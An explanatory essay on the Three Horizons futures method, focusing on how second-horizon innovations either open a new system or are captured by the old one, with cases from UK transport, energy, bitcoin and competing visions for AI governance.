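# How existing systems capture transformative innovations: the second horizon in Three Horizons thinking, with cases from AI

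## The Three Horizons framework

Three Horizons is a method from futures studies, the field that helps organisations and governments think about long-term change. Groups use it to discuss how an established way of doing something, such as supplying energy or running schools, might give way to another. They draw three curves: one for the present system, one for the system they hope for or expect in its place, and one for the innovations that people try out in between. The UK government's science office has used it to look fifty years ahead in transport, a European oil and gas company has used it to guide its research spending on renewable energy, and community leaders in Glasgow have used it to discuss climate change. *Three horizons* (Sharpe, Hodgson and colleagues, 2016) describes these uses and sets out the practice in detail.

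Most of the difficulty in the framework comes from the middle curve, the second horizon. Practitioners label innovations there H2 plus if they help a new system emerge, and H2 minus if they become part of the old system and prolong it.

### The diagram

The horizontal axis shows time, starting from today. The vertical axis shows how prevalent each pattern is in the subject under discussion, relative to the other two. A group judges the heights and sketches them by hand.

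The curve for the first horizon (H1), the dominant way of doing things now, starts high and falls. The curve for the third horizon (H3), its successor, stays low for a long time and ends on top. Between them, the second horizon (H2) rises, peaks and falls. Andrew Curry and Anthony Hodgson, two of the method's developers, explain in their chapter of Slaughter and Hines (2020), *The Knowledge Base of Futures Studies 2020*, that these shapes assume a system's fit with its surroundings rises and falls in a bell curve. At the start of the map, H1 is at its peak, about halfway through its life. H2 is about a quarter of the way through its life and still climbing, and H3 has only just begun. H3 will peak near the end of the period and then decline.

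H3Uni's *Three Horizons*, a guide from a teaching organisation that Hodgson founded, treats the smooth handover as an ideal case and outlines some less orderly ones. In one of them, "capture and extension", H1 lasts longer because it absorbs successive waves of innovation.

The same guide allows several labels for the vertical axis, among them "prevalence" and "strategic fit", but the choice affects when the first curve drops. An energy system, for example, can supply nearly everyone and still suit its surroundings less well each year. A curve showing fit drops as soon as conditions turn against the old system, while one showing prevalence drops only when people have moved to something else. The two drops can be decades apart, which gives the existing system time to take up innovations and turn them to its own purposes. Practitioners call this capture.

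All three curves are already above zero at the left-hand edge, which represents today. Practitioners care most about this feature. H3 exists now in small examples that they call "pockets of the future in the present", such as a prototype, a local council's trial or a campaign group's manifesto. H3Uni compares the horizons to a landscape in which someone on a coastal plain can see the foothills and the mountains behind them at once. The number of years the map covers depends on the subject. Curry and Hodgson suggest thirty to fifty for energy, because of its infrastructure, and fewer for computing.

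### Three horizons, three attitudes

Curry and Hodgson use energy as their main example. H1 there is a world of fossil fuels, central generation and power that is always on for anyone who can pay. Sharpe, in *Three Horizons*, an article for a healthcare journal, points out that people rely on H1 systems every day, in shops, schools, banks and hospitals, and help sustain them by taking part. H1 is also full of innovation, since engineers and managers constantly improve it on its own terms. A Three Horizons exercise nevertheless starts from the premise that H1 is becoming less suited to changing conditions. The exercise does not test this premise, and a group that thinks the present system is working well has little reason to draw the map.

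*Deepening Futures with System Structure* (Hodgson and Sharpe, 2007) uses the example of an overgrown garden to show how hard such a system can be to change. The new owner wants a wildflower meadow, so they clear the brambles and sow seed. In the first year the weeds grow back and crowd out the seedlings, and many do better than before because clearing the undergrowth has let in more light. The meadow takes over only after the owner has spent years protecting small patches.

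H3 is the meadow in this example, but in most real cases people disagree about what the third horizon should be. In energy, some want renewables, some want local generation, some want everyone to use less, and others favor hydrogen or nuclear fission. Curry and Hodgson expect several third horizons to compete, especially early on, and they think the disagreement is largely about values.

H2 is where people respond to the failings of H1 and the possibilities of H3 at the same time. Examples include German subsidies for renewables and the existing energy industry's interest in carbon capture and storage. Hodgson and Sharpe call second-horizon thinking "inherently ambiguous" because it responds to both H1 and H3.

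Each horizon also stands for an attitude towards the future. Sharpe and colleagues connect H1 with the manager, who has to keep the existing system running, H2 with the entrepreneur, who sees and acts on opportunities, and H3 with the visionary, whose ideas seem far-fetched to most people. Petchey's *Three horizons*, a toolkit for public bodies in Wales, calls the manager the "power holder", a more direct term for someone who controls the budget.

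One person can hold all three attitudes, and facilitators want participants to try each. Left to themselves, people tend to settle into one and be rude about the others. Sharpe and colleagues quote real sessions in which managers find visionaries fanciful, entrepreneurs call managers dinosaurs, and visionaries complain that entrepreneurs are misusing their vision. That last complaint is, or is close to, an accusation of capture. The entrepreneur has the awkward position of the three. Sharpe observes that most attempts at something new fail and that serving the old system is much easier, so even an entrepreneur inspired by H3 has to judge when to challenge the established organisations and when to work with them.

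In a Carnegie UK Trust inquiry into the future of rural communities, some commissioners had a reputation for thinking in terms of only one horizon. During the Three Horizons exercise, they volunteered useful views from the other two, and Sharpe and colleagues report that many earlier disagreements disappeared.

### Drawing a map: a Scottish case

Sharpe and colleagues show the exercise from start to finish using a local authority in Scotland. Scotland was introducing a new Curriculum for Excellence, which was supposed to be a radical departure from earlier teaching. The authority had to work out how to make the change while its schools went on educating children.

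The group began with the first of five steps, present concerns, in which participants describe how the current way of doing things is becoming less suited to its circumstances. In this case the pressure came from adaptive teaching software and digital delivery, which had opened up many new ways to plan an individual child's learning. Using them well meant rethinking the purpose of teachers, classrooms and schools.

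The group then described the future it wanted, with closer links between school and home, teachers who were learners themselves, and children with more responsibility for their own learning. The third step, which in practice usually merges with the second, is to look for places where some of this already happens. The Scottish participants looked at schools nearby and at education systems around the world.

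They did not turn to the second horizon until the fourth step, when they listed the innovations under way. They found many newcomers, from inside and outside the education system, who were bringing in digital platforms, including online courses.

The fifth step is to decide what to keep. Sharpe and colleagues have often seen discussions about change split into a bad old system and a good new one, and this step guards against that. H3Uni adds that people usually notice what they would miss about H1 after they have let go of it and spent time in H3.

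Facilitators typically continue past these five steps, because the finished map still has to be turned into a plan. They then ask which second-horizon innovations might prop up H1 and which might make room for H3.

The facilitators of the Scottish exercise gave participants a set of items about how things might change, and the wider discussion grew out of these prompts. The published map shows an anonymised sample of items from both the facilitators and the participants, which gives a fair idea of how the conversation went. The paper does not report whether the authority's schools changed as a result.

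Sharpe and colleagues say that a group can make a map in a few hours, though some workshops run for days. Petchey produces a rough map in thirty minutes, with five minutes for each of four questions and ten minutes for feedback.

### Why the second horizon comes last

The order runs from the present to the far future and then back to the middle. H3Uni explains that without a third horizon, nobody can tell an innovation that sustains the old system from one that transforms it.

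Petchey's history of portable music illustrates this. In the early 1990s the CD was H1. The MiniDisc, released in 1992, was smaller than a CD and much less likely to skip when jolted. The iPod followed in 2001 and held thousands of songs. Compared with the CD, both are simply better ways of carrying music. They differ once streaming is taken as H3, as Petchey does with Spotify. The iPod counts as H2 plus because it opened the way to fully digital music, while the MiniDisc left the system much as it was.

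Petchey knew how that story ended, but a group mapping the future has to choose an ending, and its labels will depend on that choice. On the future of cars in cities, Curry and Hodgson describe one camp that wants cleaner and quieter vehicles and another that wants fewer of them. The first camp would see a better electric car as progress, while the second might see it as one more reason to keep the streets full of cars. Both camps can apply the definitions correctly and still give the same car opposite labels. Petchey calls filling in the map "a very subjective exercise" and recommends doing it in a group, where people have to justify their choices to each other.

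The order also helps psychologically because, in the experience of Sharpe and colleagues, talking about H3 early lets participants drop assumptions that would otherwise limit every proposal to a small improvement on H1. Curry, in a blog post republished by The Good Men Project, notes that two other workshop methods, Robert Jungk's futures workshops and Future Search, also move from present discontents to a better future and then work back. As far as he knows, all three arose independently. He has found that starting with H3, then returning to H1 and leaving H2 for last, sometimes works even better because it shifts people out of the present. Capita's *Using the Three Horizons Method* (2026) keeps the usual opening and has participants talk about H1 in the present tense and H3 in the future tense.

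### Where the method came from

The three horizons began as advice to companies. In 1999 the McKinsey consultants Mehrdad Baghai, Stephen Coley and David White published *The Alchemy of Growth*, which told managers to look after their core business, emerging ventures and long-range bets at the same time. In that model, according to McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas*, the vertical axis shows growth in value, and ventures move over time from the third horizon to the second and then to the first. Hodgson tried the model with corporate strategists and concluded that it needed to explain better how the horizons differ in kind. He, Bill Sharpe and Curry then reworked it for a UK government project on transport infrastructure, whose reports came out in 2006, according to Future Stewards, which now looks after the method. Hodgson and Sharpe's chapter followed in 2007 and a paper by Curry and Hodgson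 in 2008.

The reworking changed what counts as success. For a McKinsey manager, a new venture succeeds if it ends up in the core business, but on a futures map the same event could be a case of capture. The futurist Andy Hines, who learned the McKinsey version at Dow Chemical, writes on his blog AndyHinesight that he used to think of H2 as the place for product line extensions. Sharpe's 2013 book on the method persuaded him that the important transition is from H1 to H3, with H2 as the zone in between.

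### What the method rests on

The knowledge behind Three Horizons comes from practitioners. Sharpe and colleagues report that they have used it in about 180 situations, trained 135 people in it, and have about 35 years of combined experience facilitating it. They write that testing the method's effectiveness is "not our intention", and they do not suggest that the work meets social science standards of rigour. Instead, they offer what Aristotle called *techne*, or know-how, and *phronesis*, the practical wisdom of acting well in particular circumstances.

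Four of the paper's five authors belonged to the International Futures Forum, which helped to create the method and promotes it, so they are not neutral judges of it. The paper does not report how many of the 180 uses went badly, and it compares none of them with groups that used another method or no method. The authors' experience is reasonable evidence that people pick up the framework quickly and find that it improves the conversation, but very weak evidence on whether an innovation that a workshop marks as H2 plus goes on to change anything. The paper presents its conclusions as propositions for others to examine, for example through comparative case studies.

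## Innovations that open a new system and innovations that prolong the old one

A group that labels an innovation H2 plus or H2 minus is making a prediction, but published definitions differ on what the prediction is. Sharpe and colleagues write that the first horizon absorbs H2 minus innovations, which then produce only marginal or incremental change. They write that H2 plus innovations "help extend the H1 systems and facilitate the emergence of H3 systems". Many other innovations fail and get neither label.

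The first half of that quotation differs from the usual summary, in which H2 plus helps the new system and H2 minus helps the old one. Here H2 plus helps both, which may be a slip. Later, the paper says only that H2 plus innovations lead on to the third horizon and that H2 minus ones may "prop up" the first. Fazey and Colvin's *Transformation* (2023) also leaves out the claim that H2 plus helps the old system, although Fazey co-wrote the 2016 paper. It says that H2 minus initiatives "improve and prolong" H1 once H1 has absorbed them, and that H2 plus initiatives create space for a radically different pattern to grow.

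Whether or not the wording is a slip, it fits real cases. A hybrid car keeps petrol stations in business and also gets drivers used to batteries. It is safer to define the two terms separately: an H2 plus innovation helps the third horizon emerge, and an H2 minus innovation becomes part of the first horizon and prolongs it. One innovation can do both. Sharpe and colleagues call the labels "not absolute", meaning that a group should explore them, and add that an H2 minus innovation is not necessarily a bad idea. For example, commuters still need working trains while planners argue about what should replace them.

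### Intention, design, role and effect

People also use different criteria to apply the labels. Squishy Computer, a technology newsletter, classifies experiments by intention. H2 minus experiments try to extend H1 using ideas from H3, and H2 plus experiments try to shift the world towards H3's values. Rousseau, in *The Future of Work in Three Horizons*, is closer to judging design. He puts the hybrid working week and the four-day week in H2 minus because they keep so much of the old arrangement, and companies that work remotely by default in H2 plus. Capita has workshop participants discuss whether existing innovations are sustaining H1, which is a question about their current role. Sharpe and colleagues define the labels by an innovation's eventual effect.

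The ecologists who developed the idea of resilience stressed adaptability and flexibility, but others have since used the word for keeping motorways open and aircraft flying through natural disasters. Sharpe and colleagues call these efforts well-intentioned but think a Three Horizons group might still count them as sustaining H1, because heavy consumption adds to the climate change that makes the disasters worse.

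Programmes intended to open a new system may also not be the ones that open it. Sharpe and Hodgson, in *Intelligent Infrastructure Futures Technology Forward Look* (2006), recall that around 1990 every major computer company and government had its own vision of a connected world and was spending heavily on it. The World Wide Web came from an inventive step that rearranged the whole approach, not directly from those programmes, though it then incorporated much of their work.

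The same design can open a new system or prolong the old one. Sharpe and Hodgson point out that a congestion charge may simply ration road space, or it may change how people live and travel, and the cameras and fee could be identical in both cases. In their 2007 chapter, Hodgson and Sharpe discuss London's decision to exempt electric cars from its charge to reduce carbon emissions. A commuter could use the exemption to give up public transport and drive in, or to move further out and drive in at the same cost. They conclude that H1's values were capturing the new technology. The commuter is hypothetical, though, and they give no figures for how many Londoners did either.

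An innovation that opens a new system can at first prolong the old one. Petchey counts the iPod as H2 plus, but people first filled it largely by copying their CDs, so in its early years it gave the CD one more use.

Most people want to know an innovation's eventual effect, which is the last of the four to become visible. Sharpe and colleagues admit that transformation is often apparent only after it has happened. Workshop participants therefore have to guess at the effect from the intention behind the innovation, its design and its present role, and two participants who disagree about a label may be looking at different evidence.

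### Two questions behind one label

Splitting the label into two questions removes much of the confusion. Does the innovation prolong the old system? Does it make the new system more likely, or bring it sooner? Answering either question requires comparing what happens with the innovation to what would have happened without it. The table below is an addition to the published method, and its examples assume that the third horizon is low-carbon travel.

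| | Makes the new system likelier or sooner | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Lengthens the old system's life** | Does both: a hybrid car that gets drivers used to batteries | Clear H2 minus: traffic software that fits more petrol cars onto the same roads |
| **Does not** | Clear H2 plus: shops and schools within walking distance of homes | Neither: a trial that ends when its grant runs out |

People tend to disagree most about innovations in the top left. A hybrid car there is H2 plus under the 2016 wording, but a critic who looks only at the old system will call it H2 minus, and both sides may have the facts right.

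The table is crude in that its right-hand column groups innovations that don't affect the new system's chances with those that reduce them, for example by using up the money or political will that a bolder change needed. "Likelier" and "sooner" can also conflict, since a compromise may make a change more certain but delay it by twenty years.

### How the pair differs from older distinctions

Writers on innovation already divided it into incremental and radical, based on the size of the change. H2 plus and H2 minus distinguish innovations that lead to a new system from those that prolong the old one, and even a radical innovation can do the latter. Sharpe and Hodgson expect a good deal of invention within H1, such as the steady doubling of components on computer chips. Incremental innovations can also add up to a new system, although Sharpe and colleagues think they mostly preserve the existing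 one.

Fazey and Colvin, adapting a scheme by Steve Waddell, classify change by the question people are asking. People adjusting a system ask whether they are doing things right, those reforming it ask what the right things to do are, and those transforming it ask what is right. They illustrate the difference with a caterpillar, which can become fatter, fitter and faster without becoming a butterfly. They also warn that a transformation can be undesirable, so an H2 plus innovation is not necessarily good.

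Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of innovation by their effect on markets. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways that existing customers already value. A disruptive one starts out worse by those standards, wins customers whom the leading firms neglect, and improves until it can take the main market. H3Uni's use of "sustaining" for H2 minus is confusing because the two frameworks often classify the same innovation differently. Low-cost airlines disrupted the established carriers, but they also made long-distance travel more ordinary, which prolongs the old pattern if the third horizon is less travel. Wind turbines supply the same electricity as a coal plant with less carbon, so they would not be disruptive by Christensen's definition, yet they may be central to a new energy system.

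### The transport case

The best-documented use of the distinction is the UK government's Intelligent Infrastructure project, for which Sharpe and Hodgson wrote their 2006 report. The UK was investing £8 billion a year in transport infrastructure, some of which would last a century. The project examined how science and technology could make transport sustainable, robust and safe over fifty years.

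Sharpe and Hodgson call the first horizon "life as usual", in which people expect to go anywhere, whenever they like, usually door to door in their own vehicle. Research the project drew on found that people spend, on average, a fairly constant 55 to 65 minutes a day on regular travel. If that holds, a faster road does not give commuters more time at home for long, because they start living further away.

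If travel speed rises from 30 to 40 miles an hour, a half-hour commute can cover 20 miles instead of 15, and the area within reach of a workplace grows by nearly 80 percent (this calculation is not in the report). Towns spread into that area, and people then need to travel further for everything else.

Technology that makes the existing system work better can also worsen its problems. Software that eases congestion lets a road carry more traffic, which encourages more people to drive on it. Some employees who work from home one or two days a week choose to live further from the office and end up commuting more miles. Sharpe and Hodgson thought that even clean, cheap, unlimited energy would only speed up the system's other damage, above all congestion. They saw a real danger that getting more out of the existing system would distract people from its deeper faults.

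Their alternative is "mobility configured", in which people have most of what they need each day within walking distance and use other transport occasionally. Sharpe and colleagues later applied the labels to this contrast. They classed innovations that made transport faster and more efficient as H2 minus, because these relieved some problems in the short term but raised demand and emissions in the longer term. They classed services tied to new urban planning, walking and cycling as H2 plus.

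The H2 minus half of that judgement is better supported, because it rests on research into how people have behaved when travel got easier. The H2 plus half is a judgement about what was likely to work. Sharpe and Hodgson describe their picture of the future as a thinking tool, not a prediction.

### How the electric car changes sides

On the transport project's map, an electric car addresses emissions but does not reduce traffic. Future Stewards' *Diagrams that aren't boring* uses a different map, with the combustion engine as H1 and the electrification of all transport as H3. A fully electric car is already part of H3 on this map, but the hybrid's place is doubtful. It can act as a bridge or help defenders of business as usual hold off more radical solutions.

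Squishy Computer's third horizon is shared transport, with fleets of driverless electric minibuses, rental bicycles and scooters, and streets turned over to parks and paths. With this third horizon, most electric cars are H2 minus because they are "the same car, but with a different power train", while robotaxis are H2 plus. But if the third horizon is less travel, even robotaxis may not count as H2 plus, since cheap driverless rides make journeys easier, and people have usually travelled more when journeys became easier.

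The same car is classified differently on different maps. Hodgson and Sharpe explain this by saying that people who hold a third horizon accept the innovations that support its principles and regard those that bolster H1 as "captured". Calling an innovation captured therefore always depends on some third horizon, even when the critic has not named one.

That does not make the labels arbitrary. Two people who both want fewer cars can still disagree about whether electric ones will help. Figures on sales and mileage would help them assess that, but would help much less if they wanted different kinds of cities.

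### Three Horizons maps of AI

Several people have applied Three Horizons to AI, though often in a different sense. *Framework for disruptive AI/ML Innovation* (2022) follows the business version, sorting a company's AI products by predictive capability and by how new their algorithms are. *AI Horizons*, a course from the Institute for the Future in California, covers short-, mid- and long-term possibilities.

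Squishy Computer uses the H2 labels in a small map of software development. Humans writing code by hand are H1, autocomplete inside the familiar programming tools is H2 minus, and agents that take on whole tasks are H2 plus. In the third horizon, agents build software for other agents, and start-ups have no humans in the loop. Someone worried about control of AI would be unlikely to draw this as the hopeful successor, since it looks more like the present system with its restraints removed.

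Balzer (2026) describes an exercise on AI governance in India, run by the Odyssean Institute and Sustainable Living Lab, that used two workshop methods for each horizon. Participants first considered who holds power over AI and who bears the risks, and concluded that large technology companies and investors dominate governance in the near term. They then developed scenarios. Their preferred one, "Harmony and Prosperity for All", balances government, industry and society, while alternatives such as "Technocratic Illusion" illustrated the risks of regulatory capture, over-regulation and social fragmentation. Finally, they worked backward from the preferred scenario to identify steps that might lead to it.

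Balzer acknowledges that his version departs from Curry and Hodgson's. His horizons are successive stages of analysis, and the second contains policy scenarios, so the exercise does not sort innovations into H2 plus and H2 minus. The organisers presented the findings at an event hosted by the chipmaker Intel ahead of India's 2026 AI summit, and a study group of government and industry people grew out of it. The H2 plus and H2 minus labels are meant to help with questions such as whether this gives the ideas a route into policy or gives industry early influence over them.

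### Rival third horizons for AI

A plausible first horizon for AI is competitive development by a few companies amid rivalry between states. *The AI tug of war*, a Future Crunch newsletter piece whose figures are best taken as rough, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at about 90 percent and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud infrastructure at two thirds. *As AI shapes our future few get to decide*, a 2025 opinion piece in Fast Company, criticises a US government plan that loosens oversight, speeds up data centre development and treats AI as a race to win. The European Union, by contrast, has put more weight on rules, and its AI Act has been in force since August 2024.

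People who want a different system disagree about what it should be. One possible third horizon keeps the companies and the competition but requires developers to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expresses the fear behind this idea when it warns that a misaligned superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" (quoted in *The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 paper that compares visions of AI's future). But MIRI does not trust competing companies to avoid this and wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence by international agreement.

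That demand belongs to another third horizon, public or international control. *Public AI*, a white paper, presents a gentler version, calling for public investment in every layer of the technology and for publicly funded utilities that would keep AI permanently available as a public good. Both versions would give AI roughly the same owner, but they have little else in common, since MIRI wants to stop the most powerful systems and *Public AI* proposes building useful ones.

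Another group wants control to be democratic and widely dispersed. In a paper for Harvard's Ash Center, Allen and colleagues base their proposals for governing AI on what they call power-sharing liberalism. *Take Back the Future*, by the British think tank Common Wealth, starts from a trilemma between safety, progress and public participation, and argues that progressives need not give up progress to get the other two. These writers want more than dispersal. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, a US research centre, warns of two routes to dystopia: companies and authoritarian states controlling powerful AI, and everyone having unrestricted access to it.

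Whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, open a new system or prolong the old one depends on the future a person wants. *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, credits them with enabling innovation and preventing concentration of power, but adds that societies then need strong defences against misuse. They are a good candidate for H2 plus for someone who wants dispersed control. To someone who wants proof of safety before release, they look like a continuation of the same race, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A supporter of public control might ask who trained the model and who will pay for the next one. Licensing AI developers would divide these people differently, since it could strengthen public control while shutting out small developers.

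The hardest disagreement is over how to classify proven safety within the present system. Its supporters can fairly say that an industry able to prove its products safe would be very different from today's. Someone who objects to a few companies holding so much power would see the same industry as H1 with its most dangerous weakness repaired. In that view, successful safety research could be H2 minus, because it would probably help H1 last longer.

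### A first horizon that is still growing

One objection to this is that the map is meant for an H1 in decline, and AI development does not seem to be declining. Investment, the number of users and the systems' abilities are all still rising, so talk of "prolonging" AI development seems odd.

One answer goes back to the gap between prevalence and fit. Critics would say that AI companies are growing faster than anyone's ability to make their products safe or hold them to account. H3Uni has a variant for this, "Collapse and Slow Recovery", in which H1's runaway success comes at the expense of some critical condition. Innovation in H2 is too weak to make up for the damage, and the system suddenly fails. H3Uni's examples are cities and regions that committed to a single industry, such as steel or textiles, which then became uncompetitive.

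The answer works only for people who already accept that the fit is getting worse. *The Stories We Govern By* also describes a vision in which intelligence, energy and abundance reinforce one another until scarcity ends. Anyone who believes that will see the first horizon as in excellent health, and growth figures cannot show whether they are right. The variant shows that a booming system can be heading for collapse, but not that the current one is.

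So the objection defeats any claim that the present way of developing AI is visibly in decline. People can still use the map conditionally, if they state what they think is going wrong and what they want instead. The objection also changes what H2 minus means in practice. With coal power, one can ask how many extra years an innovation kept the system going. AI has no declining curve to measure against, so one has to ask instead whether an innovation helped the present arrangement grow or survive a crisis that might have ended it.

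## How an existing system captures an innovation

Sharpe and colleagues give solar panels as an example of an innovation that could either transform the existing system or be captured by it. A household with panels on its roof can sell electricity as well as buy it. If storage and local generation develop far enough, they could end the dominance of the large energy companies. But those companies could also come to control the new technology, in which case the equipment would change a great deal while the balance of power between households and companies stayed much the same. The outcome depends partly on who has most influence over the rules.

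Capture happens when an incumbent system turns an innovation to its own purposes. The incumbent system is the set of organisations, rules, money flows and habits that keep the first horizon going. It has purposes only in the loose sense that people within it gain from some results and lose from others. Anyone who alleges capture has to show both that the system took up the innovation and that the innovation now serves a purpose other than the one its makers had in mind.

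### What capture is not

An innovation that nobody takes up has failed. Its makers run out of money or interest, and the old system gains nothing from it. Suppression also leaves the old system without the innovation, but in this case somebody has acted to stop it. H3Uni distinguishes crushing innovations from co-opting them. A company that buys a small rival and closes it down has suppressed the rival's product, but if the company keeps the product and redesigns it to sell more of its existing range, it has captured the innovation.

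When an existing system takes up an innovation, it is usually ordinary adoption rather than capture. If a railway fits better brakes, trains stop sooner, as the inventor intended. Adoption is harder to distinguish from capture when innovators disagree about their goals. Some early buyers of solar panels wanted lower bills, and others wanted to break up the energy companies. If those companies start selling cheap solar power, the first group gets what it wanted, but the second can reasonably call it capture.

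Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. Sharpe and colleagues observe that established companies often achieve a degree of it, and that it helps them shape how people see new possibilities and resist laws that would hurt them. Regulatory capture can therefore make it easier to capture an innovation, but either can happen without the other.

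### Capture and extension beside the other patterns

H3Uni describes four ways in which the three horizons can play out. The names below are the common short ones.

| Pattern | What happens to second-horizon innovations | What happens to the third horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth transition** | They overtake the old system and prepare the way for a new one | It takes over because it suits the new conditions better |
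| **Capture and extension** | The old system absorbs each wave and lasts longer | It stays on the margins until a deeper change comes |
| **Collapse** | They are too weak to make up for the old system's sudden failure | It emerges slowly after the chaos |
| **Overshoot** | They attract too much investment, and a bust follows the boom | It grows from what the boom paid for |

H3Uni uses the dotcom crash as its example of overshoot. In its account of collapse, the old system fails partly because it did not capture the innovations that might have kept it going, which suggests that capture is not always harmful. H3Uni considers capture and collapse more common than smooth transition, though it gives no count of cases, and it blames conflict between people attached to different horizons. Real events mix the patterns, so H3Uni offers them as aids to noticing what is going on.

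The 2008 financial crisis is an example of capture and extension. Business as usual broke down, and people demanded fundamental reform. In H3Uni's account, the dominant system resisted and allowed only minor adjustments, such as regulatory reform and quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds. The structural problem remained, so more crises and more fixes were bound to follow, while new currencies and financial structures languished.

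This example shows extension better than capture. Central banks did not take quantitative easing from people who wanted a different financial system, and the Bank of Japan had already tried it in 2001. It is also debatable whether the new regulations were minor. Bitcoin is a clearer case of capture. Its pseudonymous inventor proposed it in autumn 2008 as a way for people to pay each other without going through a financial institution. Since January 2024, Americans have been able to hold it through funds run by large asset managers such as BlackRock. Financial institutions now earn fees from an invention meant to bypass them, although anyone can still use bitcoin as its inventor intended.

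### Six lessons, and the case for buying time

Ioan Fazey and Graham Leicester developed these patterns in *Archetypes of system transition and transformation* (2022), which draws six lessons for people trying to steer a change. Hannah Metke's *Three Horizons*, an entry in an online collection of research methods, summarises much of the argument. (It attaches the plus sign to sustaining innovations and the minus sign to transformative ones, the reverse of the usual practice.)

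The lesson most relevant to capture is to maintain transformational intent. People should keep the new system as their aim and be wary when small improvements to the old one start to replace that aim. They should also keep all the patterns in mind, because several can occur together. For example, a boom in a new technology may end with established companies buying the survivors cheaply.

Fazey and Leicester also argue that somebody has to move money and staff gradually from the old system to the new, or the old one will go on using them. A transition also needs improvements that prevent a breakdown, ventures that disrupt existing habits, and small trials of the new system, so managers, entrepreneurs and visionaries have to cooperate. Many countries already have ways to oversee established businesses, start-ups and exploratory research, but Fazey and Leicester want a further layer of governance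 to manage how these fit together. Finally, they say people need to learn how to manage a transition, which is a different skill from running an organisation well.

Fazey and Leicester also accept that extending an old system can be useful because it gives people time to develop a replacement. Suppose a hospital's patient records system is failing and its replacement needs three more years of work. Patching the old system is then the responsible choice, since a collapse would harm patients without speeding up the replacement.

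The argument that an extension buys time holds only if the replacement is really on its way and the patches don't use up the money and staff it needs. Otherwise, according to Metke, people can keep pouring resources into the current system until it collapses, and some of the damage, such as the extinction of a species, is permanent. An extension that buys time and one that leads to collapse can look the same for several years, so a group that defends an extension as a way to buy time should be able to say how it is using that time.

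### Six routes into the existing system

The most visible route is purchase or hiring, as when a company buys a start-up or a ministry gives a job to its best-known critic. The newcomers have their own aims, but the buyer or employer now directs how their product, skill or reputation is used. Most societies have rules against monopolies and cartels, but Sharpe and colleagues point out that powerful companies can still buy up innovations that threaten them.

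In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied how a public body absorbs people. He looked at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor rural region, and that had promised to work through local institutions. Selznick used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off threats to it. In formal co-optation, the outsiders get public positions and some of the responsibility, but little power. In informal co-optation, people who could harm the organisation get real influence, usually without any announcement.

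The authority gave this second kind of influence to the region's established farming interests, which then steered its agricultural work towards better-off farmers. An agency that absorbs outsiders can therefore change too. Selznick's distinction also suggests checking, for any appointment, whether the newcomer can alter a decision.

Funding on the incumbent's terms can change an innovation even when everyone stays in the same job. When Sharpe and colleagues worked with community leaders in Glasgow on climate change, the outcomes that grant givers required conflicted with what the people affected valued in life. *Beyond instrumentalism* (Wittmayer, de Geus and colleagues, 2020) describes something similar across Europe. It reviews 37 articles on social innovation in energy, a broad term that includes energy cooperatives and neighbourhood-run heating systems. From 2018 to 2020, the European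 Union funded research on this kind of innovation as a means to its existing goal of a secure, sustainable, affordable and competitive energy system. On such terms, neighbours who wanted more say over their energy can become a delivery partner for EU policy. They may accept this knowingly because they need money for equipment.

Incumbents can also adopt only the parts of an innovation that fit their existing system. A power company might adopt solar panels but have no interest in households owning them. Fazey and Colvin reproduce a ranking of places to intervene in a system, which helps to predict which parts an incumbent will adopt. Changes to numbers, such as the size of a payment to households, affect the system least, and policy often targets them. Changes to the system's goals, and to the beliefs behind those goals, affect it far more. An incumbent can therefore accept many changes to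 numbers without becoming a different system.

Adrian Smith and Rob Raven, who study how new technologies develop in protected niches such as subsidised trials, described the innovator's side of this choice in 2012. An innovation can "fit and conform", becoming competitive under existing market rules, or its supporters can "stretch and transform", changing the rules to favour it. A solar cooperative that fits and conforms sells its power at the going price, while one that tries to stretch and transform might campaign for the right to supply its neighbours directly. Cheap solar power can drive a coal plant out of business under the existing rules, so an innovation can conform without being captured. But conforming makes capture easier, because the innovators have already removed whatever did not fit.

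Sometimes an incumbent keeps the whole innovation but redefines its goal. Wittmayer and colleagues report the criticism that policymakers take over community projects based on trust and reciprocity and treat them as ways to improve efficiency. A project can keep the same members and equipment while its goal changes. Environmental promises can be redefined in the same way. A university that promises to become carbon neutral can count the emissions from its own buildings but leave out its staff's flights. Its goal then changes from no longer adding to climate change to balancing its carbon accounts.

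Measuring success by the old system's standards captures an innovation more slowly. An energy cooperative might let members vote on prices and spend its surplus on insulating poorer homes. In a table that compares suppliers on price alone, it looks small and expensive, and the easiest way to improve its position is to stop insulating homes. If it refuses to change and closes, this capture can easily be mistaken for failure, because the figures will show that the cooperative was uncompetitive. Wittmayer and colleagues complain that researchers often treat social innovations as niches that should scale up like a new technology, although not all of them are meant for a market.

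Writing an idea into procedure has the best claim to count as success, because it can make the idea last. Tessa de Geus, who co-wrote *Beyond instrumentalism*, worked with six European cities that were aiming for climate neutrality by 2050. They used transition management, an approach to governing in which people from different sectors set long-term goals and revise their plans as they learn. In the Erasmus University Rotterdam interview *Keeping your radical core in transition management is a balancing act*, she describes how organisations in Brest turned a shared promise to change into performance agreements. They wrote the agreements for themselves, then monitored and reported on their own progress, which made it hard for anyone else to check whether they were keeping their commitments.

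De Geus also mentions a participant who had to change a city's tendering process, which took up all their time. She declines to say whether that was time well spent, because what counts as radical differs from city to city. In Mouscron, Belgium, for example, just having government departments work together on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals was new.

### Four dynamics of capture

De Geus's dissertation, *Capturing change*, describes capture as a back-and-forth process in which a social innovation is sometimes radical and sometimes co-opted. From work in seven European cities and on social innovation in energy, she identifies four dynamics: instrumentalisation, delegitimisation, (dis)empowerment and strategic capture.

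Instrumentalisation means using an innovation as a tool for goals that somebody else has set, so it overlaps with capture through funding and through redefined goals. In *Legitimizing change*, an outline of her research, de Geus takes the history of "social innovation" in policy as her case. Wittmayer and colleagues accept that the pressure to cut emissions and keep the grid stable calls for some practical use of people's initiatives. But they argue that the usual approach is too narrow even on practical grounds, because policymakers who see the initiatives only as a tool underestimate what the initiatives could achieve.

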